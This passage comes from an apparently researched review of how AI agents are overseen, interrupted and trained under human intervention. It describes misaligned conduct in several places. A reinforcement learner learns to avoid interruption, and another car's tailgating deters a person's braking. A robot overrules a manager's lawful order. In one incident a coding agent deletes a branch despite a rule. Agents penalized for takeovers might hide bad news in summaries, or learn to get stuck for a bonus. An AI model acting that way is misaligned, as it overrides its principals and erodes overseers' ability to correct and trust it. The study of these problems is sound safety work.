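- It can propose the action and wait. The overseer, who knows U, either allows it or switches the agent off.

A perfectly rational overseer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so an agent that waits for the overseer's decision gets every good outcome and none of the bad ones. Suppose a change to the shop's website has a 90% chance of earning £100 and a 10% chance of losing £500. Acting at once earns £90 − £50 = £40 on average, and switching off earns nothing. Waiting earns £90 on average, because the overseer blocks the change whenever it would lose money.

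In general, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is the smaller of two amounts:

gain = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

When an agent waits for a rational overseer to approve or veto an action, the expected gain is the smaller of two amounts, the benefit it would give up by switching off and the harm it would risk by acting. If these are £90 and £50, waiting gains £50. Neither amount can be negative, so a rational overseer's veto never makes things worse. If the agent is certain how much people would value the action, one of the amounts is zero and the veto gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent's reason to leave its off switch alone comes from uncertainty about what people want.

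The result changes if the overseer makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error, so the choice between deferring to the overseer and acting alone depends on which has the higher average payoff. If the overseer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the website change is worth 0.9 × £90 − 0.1 × £50 = £76 with oversight, still much more than if the agent acts alone. The second row below shows the same change when the chance of a loss is only 1%.

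| Chance of losing £500 | Act at once | Ask a perfect overseer | Ask one who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £40 | £90 | £76 | 36% |
| 1% | £94 | £99 | £88.60 | 5% |

An overseer worth consulting about a risky change can do more harm than good on a safe one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

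This calculation uses the single-action inequality but leaves out the cost of the review. If the overseer stops a share d of harmful changes and a share f of good ones, asking about the risky change gains £50·d − £90·f compared with acting. An overseer who caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands, would have to refuse fewer than about 7.6% of good changes for the veto to be worth having.

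Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake, and an agent whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is then

gain = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s measures how strongly the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the overseer reverses the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from the information in the overseer's decisions. The second is what it would lose if the off switch were triggered at random. The veto helps when the agent is unsure and the overseer's decisions track the action's true value.

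In the paper's simulations, making an agent doubt itself all the time as a safety measure reduced its usefulness, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. The agent does best when its doubt matches how much it doesn't know.

The game is a simplification in which asking has no drawbacks, the decision happens only once, and the overseer is the only source of information. If there were other sources, the agent might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. The game also describes the incentives of an idealized agent that calculates averages, not how a language model decides when to ask.

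### Obedience to a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up to the first paper, examines whether an agent should obey orders that it thinks are mistaken. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer the person's preferences from the orders.

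A robot that obeys every order does exactly as well as the person's orders, but a robot that learns from those orders can do better. Suppose a manager picks the best of ten suppliers only half the time but has no consistent bias. After enough orders, the robot can work out how the manager weighs price against speed, and then pick the best supplier nearly every time. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the best possible robot would also follow every order, which is the right policy only when the person is perfectly rational.

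In simulations, a robot that inferred what a person wanted from their orders obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more often the person erred, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn, because an erratic person's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people can care about. Suppose the model covers price and speed but not tax law. The manager orders from a slow, expensive supplier because the cheap one can't provide valid invoices. The robot takes this for a mistake, overrules the manager and breaks the law. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than they would have by obeying blindly. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were safer. They obeyed more than they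 needed to but still eventually outperformed the person.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one taken alone. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, this helped when features were missing and didn't hurt later performance when they weren't. For now, they advise building robots that err on the side of obedience, though they expect the best robots eventually to disobey some orders.

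In the off-switch game, too, an agent that decides whether its overseer is too unreliable to ask has to rely on its own estimates of U and of the overseer's errors. If those estimates are wrong, it will stop asking when it most needs correcting. The toddler's car is a convincing example because we can all see that the car is right, but the car can't check its judgment against ours.

### Keeping the right when most overrides are poor

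The field studies are fairly strong evidence against routinely overriding a good predictive tool. Most of the judges would have done better to follow the risk score. This alone doesn't justify taking away their right to override it, because the right can be valuable even if the average override makes the decision worse.

A study can misjudge the value of overrides because a few may matter far more than the rest. Suppose 99 overrides in 100 each waste £50, and the hundredth stops an email that would have cost £20,000. The average override is then worth about £150, but a study of 50 overrides has a 60% chance of missing the important one, and every override in it would then appear harmful. Studies with thousands of cases, like the one on bail, are much less likely to have this problem. But even they provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in a million actions, or about failures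 that first appear in next year's agent.

An organization can also allow overrides but discourage the poor ones. Zalando would probably have done better by allowing only the overrides that looked profitable than by banning them all or allowing them all. A ban would have wasted the managers' knowledge of fashion, which made some of their prices better than the algorithm's.

Stopping an agent also takes less skill than steering it. Participants in the robot study had to find a better movement from an awkward position, whereas someone who presses stop only has to recognize that stopping is better than continuing. A company might reasonably let every employee pause an agent but only a few rewrite its plan. This works less well when stopping is dangerous, such as when the agent is halfway through moving a customer database.

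Some overrides change the agent's goal instead of predicting how best to meet it. Researchers can count bail judges' mistakes because the law sets the judges' goal. But a developer who halts an agent because they no longer want the feature has changed the goal, so the agent's greater accuracy at the original task doesn't show that the override was wrong. A study that scored the override against that task would still count it as an error.

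## How interruptions affect an agent at work on a task

When a developer changes the goal halfway through a task, the agent has to take in the new instruction, work out which parts of its plan still hold, keep or undo the steps it has already taken, and then resume. The agent or the software around it can fail at any of these points. How often it is worth interrupting an agent therefore depends partly on how well it handles interruptions.

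### Stopping, undoing and resuming

When someone stops an agent in the middle of an action, the system might abort the action immediately, finish the current step or roll back (*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, 2025). If the shop's agent is merging two customer lists, aborting may leave a half-merged list, while finishing the step may do what the developer wanted to prevent.

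The servers that run the model have a similar problem. They usually handle a changed instruction by cancelling the old request and sending a new one, but output from the old request may already be waiting to go out. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the chip company Nvidia that first blocks all output from the old version of the request, then works out which finished computations the new version can reuse. In tests that replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system let no obsolete output through.

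Stopping an agent can prevent its next step without leaving the work in a state the user can trust. This happened often in the 30 incidents that Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed from public bug reports about three coding agents. In one, a resumed task showed an older history as if it were current, so the user couldn't tell what the agent had done. In 16 of the 30, the user noticed the problem only after it had caused damage. Yan chose well-documented failures, so these counts can't show how common such problems are.

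Whether a step can be undone after an interruption depends on decisions made long before it. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), undo is available only where designers made the operation save what is needed to reverse it. In one of Yan's incidents, an agent deleted a branch of a developer's code despite a rule against it, and the branch survived only because a remote copy existed.

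Resuming an interrupted task also takes extra work. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this in *Handoff Debt* by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and having a second agent take over the same files. When the second agent ran on the same model as the first and had only the files, it needed a median of 99 events (its own actions and their results) to finish. It needed 41 with the full log of the first agent's work and about 54 with short notes. These records improved the share of tasks solved less, from 46% to between 51% and 53%. Without a record, the second agent had to rediscover what the first had changed, what it had tested and why.

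An agent keeps its history after an ordinary interruption because it continues in the same session, but loses it if the work restarts in a new one. After a takeover, the agent still has its history but may find that files have changed without explanation. KC and Budathoki tested only agents taking over from agents, but a developer who edits some code by hand could probably save the agent work by adding a line about what changed.

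Other machines can also have trouble when a person hands back control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) found that when a supervisor temporarily took control of a simulated drone, the navigation program's memory of its situation deteriorated, and it flew worse afterwards. Longer overrides did more damage. Language-model agents may cope better because they keep a written history instead of this kind of memory, but a takeover can also change their surroundings.

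### Adapting to a changed request

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench to test how web-browsing agents handle new instructions. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. A model rewrote each request to be incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, then wrote a message that supplied the missing detail (an addition), corrected the mistake (a revision) or removed the unnecessary condition (a retraction). The researchers checked the messages by hand.

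For each task, the agent first worked on the faulty request without interruption. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. A task counted as a success only if the result matched the corrected request.

In one map task, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It opened the directions page, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go". Then the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city. In a failed run, the agent treated this as a change to the wording of its answer. It left the old starting point in the "From" field, so the times it reported were for the wrong trip. In a successful run, the agent undid the step it had based on the old request by changing the field, then had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

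The table shows the share of tasks each model completed after the interruption. Figures in parentheses are for runs in which the agent never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
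| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The messages helped every model, most of all when they corrected a mistake. But no agent received the correct request from the start, so the table can't show how much harm the interruption itself did. An agent that failed after a message might have failed even without the interruption.

Better evidence comes from tasks where the agent succeeded without the message. Across all models and types, the agent failed in 70 of 335 such runs (21%) when it received the message. Opus 4.5 failed in 8 of 76 runs, and Mistral in 15 of 39. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent may not do the same thing twice. Still, they suggest that even a correct and relevant message can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete, and that the risk is much greater with a weaker agent.

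Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. Opus 4.5, for example, had completed about 50% of the addition tasks by then and only 55% after 30 actions. An overseer who corrects an agent on a task of this length could check its work after about ten actions. If the correction hasn't worked by then, waiting longer probably won't help. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

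### How much participation helps

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, compare different amounts of human involvement in the same tasks. Their benchmark, HAS-Bench, defines five levels:

1. The agent works alone.
2. The agent asks for input only at key points.
3. The human and the agent are equal partners.
4. The human leads and the agent assists.
5. The human does most of the work and calls on the agent when needed.

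The researchers ran only levels 1, 3 and 4. No real people took part, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the humans. At level 3, the simulated human mostly responded when the agent asked for information, feedback or permission. At level 4, it also volunteered information at a fixed point in the task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent too, the results were:

| Level | Coding tasks solved | Coding score | Research tasks solved | Research score |
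|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: agent alone | 39.1% | 54.8 | 13.3% | 40.7 |
| 3: equal partners | 52.2% | 66.6 | 66.7% | 77.3 |
| 4: human leads | 63.5% | 79.2 | 70.0% | 82.7 |

Tasks are scored out of 100, with partial credit. Moving from level 1 to level 3 raised the research score by 36.7 points and recovered 17 of the 26 research tasks (65.4%) that the agent had failed alone. These are the benchmark's best results, and they come from one model on 30 tasks. Averaged over five models and six kinds of work, equal partnership raised the share of tasks solved by 8.4 percentage points and the score by 11.5 points.

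The gains also depended on whether the agent could use what people told it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 1.7% of coding tasks both with and without help, even though the simulated humans took 41% of the steps when they helped.

Average results were still rising at level 4, but the gains had become uneven. Volunteered information led to success on 27 tasks that had failed at level 3 and to failure on 13 that had succeeded. In coding, 19 tasks improved and 6 got worse, but in research 8 improved and 7 got worse, so the extra participation produced a net gain of only one research task.

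A model reviewed the 13 broken tasks and attributed seven to input that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input. It attributed none to an unrelated mistake by the agent. This is hard to believe, since agents sometimes fail a task they have solved before, so the model's explanations are less reliable than the counts.

Experiments with simulated humans don't show whether real people would help an agent as much. On a sample of 60 tasks, the agent solved 15% alone, 27% when GPT-4.1 played the human, and between 30% and 40% when each of three other models did. The size of the benefit therefore depended on which model played the human.

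*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software, did use real experts. It compared two ways of involving them in tasks in a code editor. In the first, an expert watched the agent, took over after a serious error or before an irreversible action, and then handed control back. In the second, the agent could ask the expert to carry out a step. These are the results for mid-level tasks, which require a series of operations in one program:

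| Agent and arrangement | Success | Interventions per task | Expert's time at the controls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 26.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5, expert takes over | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
| GPT-5, agent asks | 33.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 6.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL, expert takes over | 66.7% | 3.9 | 62.4 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, agent asks | 13.3% | 0.2 | 2.6 seconds |

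Takeovers helped far more than agents' requests for help, mainly because the agents seldom asked. They never asked on the easiest tasks, even though Qwen2.5-VL failed most of those when working alone. An overseer who relies on such an agent to ask for help will not hear about most of its failures.

Takeovers look less impressive once the experts' time is counted. Across all the software in the benchmark, people needed an average of 83 seconds to do a mid-level task, so 62 seconds of help may amount to most of the job. For the easiest tasks, takeovers raised success to 100%, but the experts spent 16 to 21 seconds in control. People needed an average of 15 seconds to do a whole task at that level, so the experts may have done some of these tasks for the agent. These figures also exclude the time the experts spent watching.

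The experts' time may have been better spent answering the agents' few requests than taking over. For GPT-5, each second of help raised the success rate by about 2.4 percentage points when the agent asked, and by about 1 point when the expert took over. But judging from the percentages, there seem to have been only 15 mid-level tasks, in which case asking helped each model complete only one more task.

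InterruptBench also tested repeated interruptions by splitting a correction into three messages. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three. Each message contained information the agent needed, so the rise doesn't show that interrupting more often is better. When a single message contained the whole correction, Opus succeeded in 52–55% of tasks. DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Mistral also did worse with three messages than with one, while Sonnet and Haiku did about the same. The comparison is rough, since the original requests in the three-message runs also contained more faults. Even so, an overseer with three corrections would probably do better to send them together.

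### When to step in

An overseer can let a struggling agent try again or help it straight away. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested this choice in the video game Minecraft, with ten experienced players as the experts. Their agent broke each job into smaller tasks and counted an attempt as failed if time ran out. It asked for help only after more than a set number of failures in a row.

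One test was to make a stone pickaxe. An agent that doesn't know the game may try to mine stone with its bare hands, which doesn't work. Even with a wooden pickaxe, it may wander the surface because it doesn't know that the easiest way to find stone is to dig down. It may not learn this from more attempts, but a player can explain it in a sentence.

Raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Part of this drop may come from the agent spending longer on its own attempts, which increases the total time. With limits above three, the success rate fell sharply, but on the easier task of making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five.

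Wang, He and Lu suggest that an agent left alone too long on a hard task can get into a situation it can't escape. Longer waits also made the total time less predictable, because the agent sometimes got lucky and sometimes repeated the same mistake. Waiting didn't remove the need for help, as players still spent about 50 to 60 seconds on the pickaxe however high the limit was, roughly the time needed to find out what the agent didn't know and tell it.

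The limit of three shouldn't be applied to other agents, since it comes from one job in a game and depends on how long each attempt is allowed to last. The difference between the two jobs is a more useful guide. Letting an agent retry makes sense when it has a fair chance of finding the answer and a failed attempt does little harm. It makes much less sense when the agent lacks a fact it can't discover by trying, or when each failure makes the next attempt harder.

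Stepping in early isn't always best either. InterruptBench varied when the message arrived. At 20% of the way through the original run, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both succeeded in 47% of tasks. At 80%, Opus rose to 57% while Sonnet fell to 42%. Zou and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reuse their earlier work and repair the parts that no longer fit, while weaker ones keep relying on outdated assumptions. Sonnet's drop was only eight tasks, so it could easily be chance. But if the pattern is real, correcting a weaker agent late may work less well than restarting it with a better instruction.

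Delaying an interruption also risked little in these tasks, because the agent mostly looked things up or changed settings on a test site. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to wait before stopping an agent that is about to email customers.

Work is hard to hand over just after a failed test. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, when a second agent received only the files, it needed the most events if the first agent had seen a test fail and had just started on a repair. The files don't show which test failed or what the repair was for. An overseer who can wait might let the agent finish the repair first, or ask for a note on what went wrong.

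### What the person contributes

HAS-Bench also compared three kinds of human input. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback comments on work the agent has produced, and control allows, blocks or changes an action. GPT-4.1 was again the agent. The table gives the share of tasks recovered after the agent had failed alone:

| What made the task hard | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
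|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Unstated requirements | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people with different needs | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| A goal that changes | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

Clarification worked best when the agent lacked information at the start, and feedback worked best when there was a draft to improve. Offering all three kinds of intervention was best only when the goal changed, and that group contained no more than 18 tasks. Several of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results give little support to the idea that offering more kinds is always better.

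The agent's success also depended on the simulated human's personality. The researchers gave the simulated humans different characters, such as a detailed senior reviewer and an impatient programmer. The success rate with the best character was 22 percentage points higher than with the worst in coding, and 33 points higher in research. The humans' share of the steps hardly varied between characters, so counting interventions would not have revealed most of this difference.

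The form of the advice also mattered in Minecraft. In one version, players read the agent's log and wrote advice that went straight into its plan. The agent then completed 68% of the hard jobs, compared with 10% alone, and each job took 310 seconds of a player's time. In another version, a model trained to question experts asked the player for the information it needed and turned the answers into a plan. The success rate rose to 82%, and the player's time fell to 79 seconds per job. Players in the first version seem to have spent most of their time working out what the agent needed to know.

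People can prevent unauthorized actions more reliably by approving or refusing them than by answering an agent's questions or giving it feedback. HAS-Bench included 35 tasks with actions that needed a person's permission, such as changing a customer's booking. When the simulated human could only answer questions, the agent avoided unauthorized actions in 51% of these tasks. The figure was 54% when the human could only give feedback and 100% when the agent could ask for permission.

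## How interventions during training shape what an agent learns

An interruption can affect an agent's later tasks if the record of the interrupted task becomes training data. Suppose the shop's coding agent breaks the payment module, the developer repairs it by hand, and all the tests then pass. A training method that rewards only passing tests will reinforce everything the agent did, including the step that broke the module. If the method instead penalizes the agent whenever a person steps in, the agent might learn to write better code or to hide its riskier edits.

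Most research on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to earn more.

### A robot that stops going outside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going out is then only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside even when it isn't raining, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

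If the person stops a share q of the robot's trips outdoors, going out is worth 1 − q, so the robot gives up outdoor work once q exceeds 40%.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts by treating an interruption as an action the robot takes, rather than something that happens to it. Outdoors, the robot can either carry a box, which still earns 1, or "stop", which earns 0. The person's button forces it to stop. The robot then needs a learning rule that values going outside by what it could earn there, regardless of what the person made it do.

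Two standard rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ on this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each action they move the estimate a little towards a target:

Sarsa: target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: target = r + γ · (the highest Q available in s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action the robot actually takes next, and γ discounts later rewards. Going out earns nothing by itself, so r is 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), the targets for going out are:

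| Rule | Dry day | Rainy day, forced stop | Average | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Stay in and sort for 0.6 |
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | Go out |

Sarsa is an on-policy rule, so it learns the value of the behavior the robot follows, including forced stops. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of the best behavior while the robot follows another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the robot chooses its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so by having the update use an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

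Q-learning alone is not enough, because it too will average the ones and zeros if the designers record a shutdown as one possible result of carrying a box. The robot will then stay inside.

### What the guarantee requires

The robot can learn that carrying earns 1 only if it sometimes gets to carry. The proof therefore requires it to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can do because it ignores the button with a small probability. That probability can shrink over time, for example as c/log(t) after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button would fail 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. These failures are a drawback in an emergency stop, but the probability needs to shrink this slowly only if someone presses the button at every step.

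The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so none of its mistakes are permanent. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that might delete a customer database. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how long the learning takes.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the reward is already correct. If rain damages the robot but the reward doesn't reflect this, the robot will keep going out in the rain and the person will have to keep stopping it. Safe interruptibility keeps the robot from learning to avoid its overseer, but it does so by keeping the robot from learning anything from the interruption. This is a poor fit for a developer who stops a coding agent and hopes that it won't repeat the mistake.

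Several agents learning together can lose the guarantee even if each one uses a safe rule. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. The cars are rewarded for speed and penalized slightly for driving too close together. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but never when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, and Adam no longer dares to brake, even in snow.

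El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that suitable learning rules remain safe if every agent observes the others' actions and learns the value of the group's combined actions. An agent that observes only its own actions can't tell another agent's forced stop from a change in the world. The researchers solve this by signaling every agent when someone interrupts any of them, and leaving those steps out of the training data.

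Leaving interrupted work out of an agent's training data is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turned out. Suppose an agent's shortcut breaks the shop's website half the time, and the developer steps in whenever it does. If the training data omit those cases, the shortcut will appear to work every time. Real overseers often interrupt because of what they have just seen, so deleting interrupted work from the agent's logs could easily hide its worst mistakes.

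### Credit for a rescue

Interruptions are also used to train robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, explains that a person often takes over when a robot errs, and that these takeovers become training data. The person usually then finishes the task or gets the robot out of trouble, which makes it harder to tell which of the robot's own actions were good.

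Suppose a robot can grip a latch carefully, which works 80% of the time without help, or roughly, which works 10% of the time. A person takes over after every failure and completes the task in 95% of those cases. With this help, the task succeeds 99% of the time when the robot starts with the careful grip and 95.5% when it starts with the rough one. The difference between the grips shrinks from 70 percentage points to 3.5, and it would disappear if the person always succeeded. If the rough grip is slightly faster, the robot may well learn to use it instead.

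An off-policy rule doesn't automatically solve this. Q-learning bases the value of a jammed latch on the action with the highest estimated value in that situation, which is probably the person's. The result is right once the robot can make the same recovery itself, but too high until then.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) presents a remedy, tested on a robot arm that puts a cup in a holder, locks a latch and moves an egg. A pretrained model proposes movements, and a smaller program learns to adjust them. The learning relies on critics, which are programs that predict how much reward will follow an action. The method works as follows:

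1. The system splits the work into half-second chunks and records who was in control at each moment.
2. It marks a boundary wherever a chunk mostly under the robot's control comes just before one mostly under the person's.
3. An ordinary task critic learns from all the data, including successes that followed a rescue.
4. An "intervention-censored" critic learns from the same data but treats each boundary as a failure.
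5. The robot learns to choose actions that the task critic rates highly, with a penalty for any action that the censored critic rates below the pretrained model's proposal. It also learns to imitate the person's corrections.

In simplified notation, the censored critic's target is

target = R − c·m + (1 − m)·γ·V

where R is the reward during the chunk, V is the predicted value of what comes next, and m is 1 at a boundary and 0 elsewhere. At a boundary, everything that happened after the takeover drops out and the robot pays a cost c. The researchers set c to 1, the same size as the reward for success. A jam followed by a rescue therefore scores −1, when an ordinary critic would give it almost full credit.

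Working alone after training, the robot succeeded in 89 of 90 attempts at the three tasks, compared with 81 of 90 for a version trained without the censored critic. Chance variation between attempts probably does not explain the gap, but training each version again might have produced a different one.

The difference is clearer in the number of takeovers during training. The averages in *TORL-VLA* imply that, over the last 100 practice episodes at locking the latch, takeovers fell from about 13.9 per episode in the first 50 to 7.5 in the last 50. Without the censored critic, they fell only from 13.7 to 13.1. It is a little puzzling that the method worked so well, because the training data contained only about one boundary per episode. Many takeovers may have been too short, or too close together, to count as boundaries.

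The cost c also gives the robot a reason to prevent takeovers, which is the problem Orseau and Armstrong set out to avoid. A robot arm on a workbench can prevent them only by working better, but a software agent might also do so by leaving bad news out of its summary, much as Bob's car kept Adam from braking. *TORL-VLA* assumes that a takeover reliably indicates a coming failure, but Claude Code users also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to do the next step themselves. Penalizing an agent for those interruptions would punish it for good work.

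### Rewarding the correction

In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues take the opposite approach and give the robot a bonus for the actions a person takes during an intervention. The corrections in their study were often no better than the robot's own moves, so the method uses them as hints about what to try rather than as correct answers. People also sometimes favored a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that closely imitated every correction could learn a mixture of the two.

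The bonus could reward the robot for needing help. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 and every step under human control earns a bonus of 0.1. A 20-step takeover then adds 2 to the value of getting stuck, twice the reward for finishing. A single critic would pass this value back to the actions that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to get stuck.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

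task critic's target = r + γ · (task critic's value of the next step)

optimistic critic's target = r + b + γ · (task critic's value of the next step)

The bonus b is zero unless a person is in control. The robot learns to choose the actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, but both critics use the task critic's estimate of future reward, which never includes the bonus. The bonus therefore raises the rating of a correction in the situation where the person made it, but not the ratings of the actions before it.

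Teegavarapu and colleagues first illustrated this with a program that had to cross a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck. It reached the goal when it had two critics. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version did about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

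The best evidence for the bonus comes from comparing Q-OIL with the same method when b is zero. A two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, and to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker:

| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack: success in 30 attempts | 0% | 50% |
| Backpack: share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
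| Coffee: success in 10 attempts | 30% | 70% |
| Coffee: share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The coffee result could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the backpack result unless training runs vary a lot. The bonus is most useful when the overseer can make mistakes. In simulations where a perfect expert gave the corrections, methods that simply imitate the expert were competitive.

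Q-OIL doesn't pass the bonus back to earlier actions, but its task critic can still credit an action for a success that came only after a rescue. The censored critic prevents this, so combining the two methods might work better than using either alone.

### Budgets and the cost of switching

In both methods a person has to watch the robot and decide when to step in. Two algorithms from 2021 let the robot decide when to hand over control, and their way of counting the person's effort is still useful. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the person as

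burden = L·C + D

where C is the number of times control changes hands, L is the time each change takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs, each lasting one unit of time. Suppose a person performs 20 actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each need 20 changes of control, for a burden of 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each need only four changes, for a burden of 4L + 20. If each change takes as long as five actions, the burden drops from 120 to 40.

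An earlier algorithm, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's. It gives the person control when the predicted difference exceeds a limit and returns control to the robot as soon as the difference drops below that limit, so control can switch back and forth. LazyDAgger reduces this switching by using a second, lower limit for returning control to the robot. While the person is in control, it also compares the robot's proposed action with the person's actual action instead of relying on a prediction.

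Hoque and colleagues tested both on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials each:

| Algorithm | Successes | Changes of control | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger burdens the person less whenever a change of control takes more than about 28% as long as an action. But the person performed almost half of the actions, so the eight successes were partly the person's work. The robot had also stopped learning by then. In three simulated tasks where it was still learning, LazyDAgger cut changes of control by 46% to 79% and performed at least as well, although another program played the person's role in those tests.

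*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the overseer set a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several versions of its control program disagree about what to do, and risk as one minus its estimated chance of success. With a budget of 1%, it sets separate limits for novelty and risk so that 1% of the situations it has met so far would exceed each one. The total can therefore reach twice the budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, the robot asked at 1.15% of steps because of novelty and at 0.79% because of risk.

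After training, this robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot whose overseer had chosen when to step in. It needed fewer interventions per successful training episode (0.88 against 1.49) but more than twice as many human actions (43.6 against 20.3). Those actions gave it more examples to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage but can't explain all of it, because a version that ignored novelty received 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times.

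People also find it hard to choose when to intervene when they are watching several robots. In a study with ten participants, each person oversaw three simulated robots. When participants had to monitor all three and decide when to help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. When the robots used ThriftyDAgger to request help, they completed 9.2, even though the participants also played a memory card game between requests.

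### Intervening less as the robot improves

Recent systems tend to use a lot of human help early in training and less later. HIL-SERL (2025), whose set-up Teegavarapu and colleagues adopted for their robots, starts from a small set of human demonstrations. The robot then practices by itself while a person watches and takes over if it gets stuck or is about to fail, and it also learns from the person's actions. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), which trains large pretrained robot models in a similar way, the person intervened less as the robot learned the task, and eventually not at all. Hoque and colleagues likewise suggest budgeting more human help for training than for later use.

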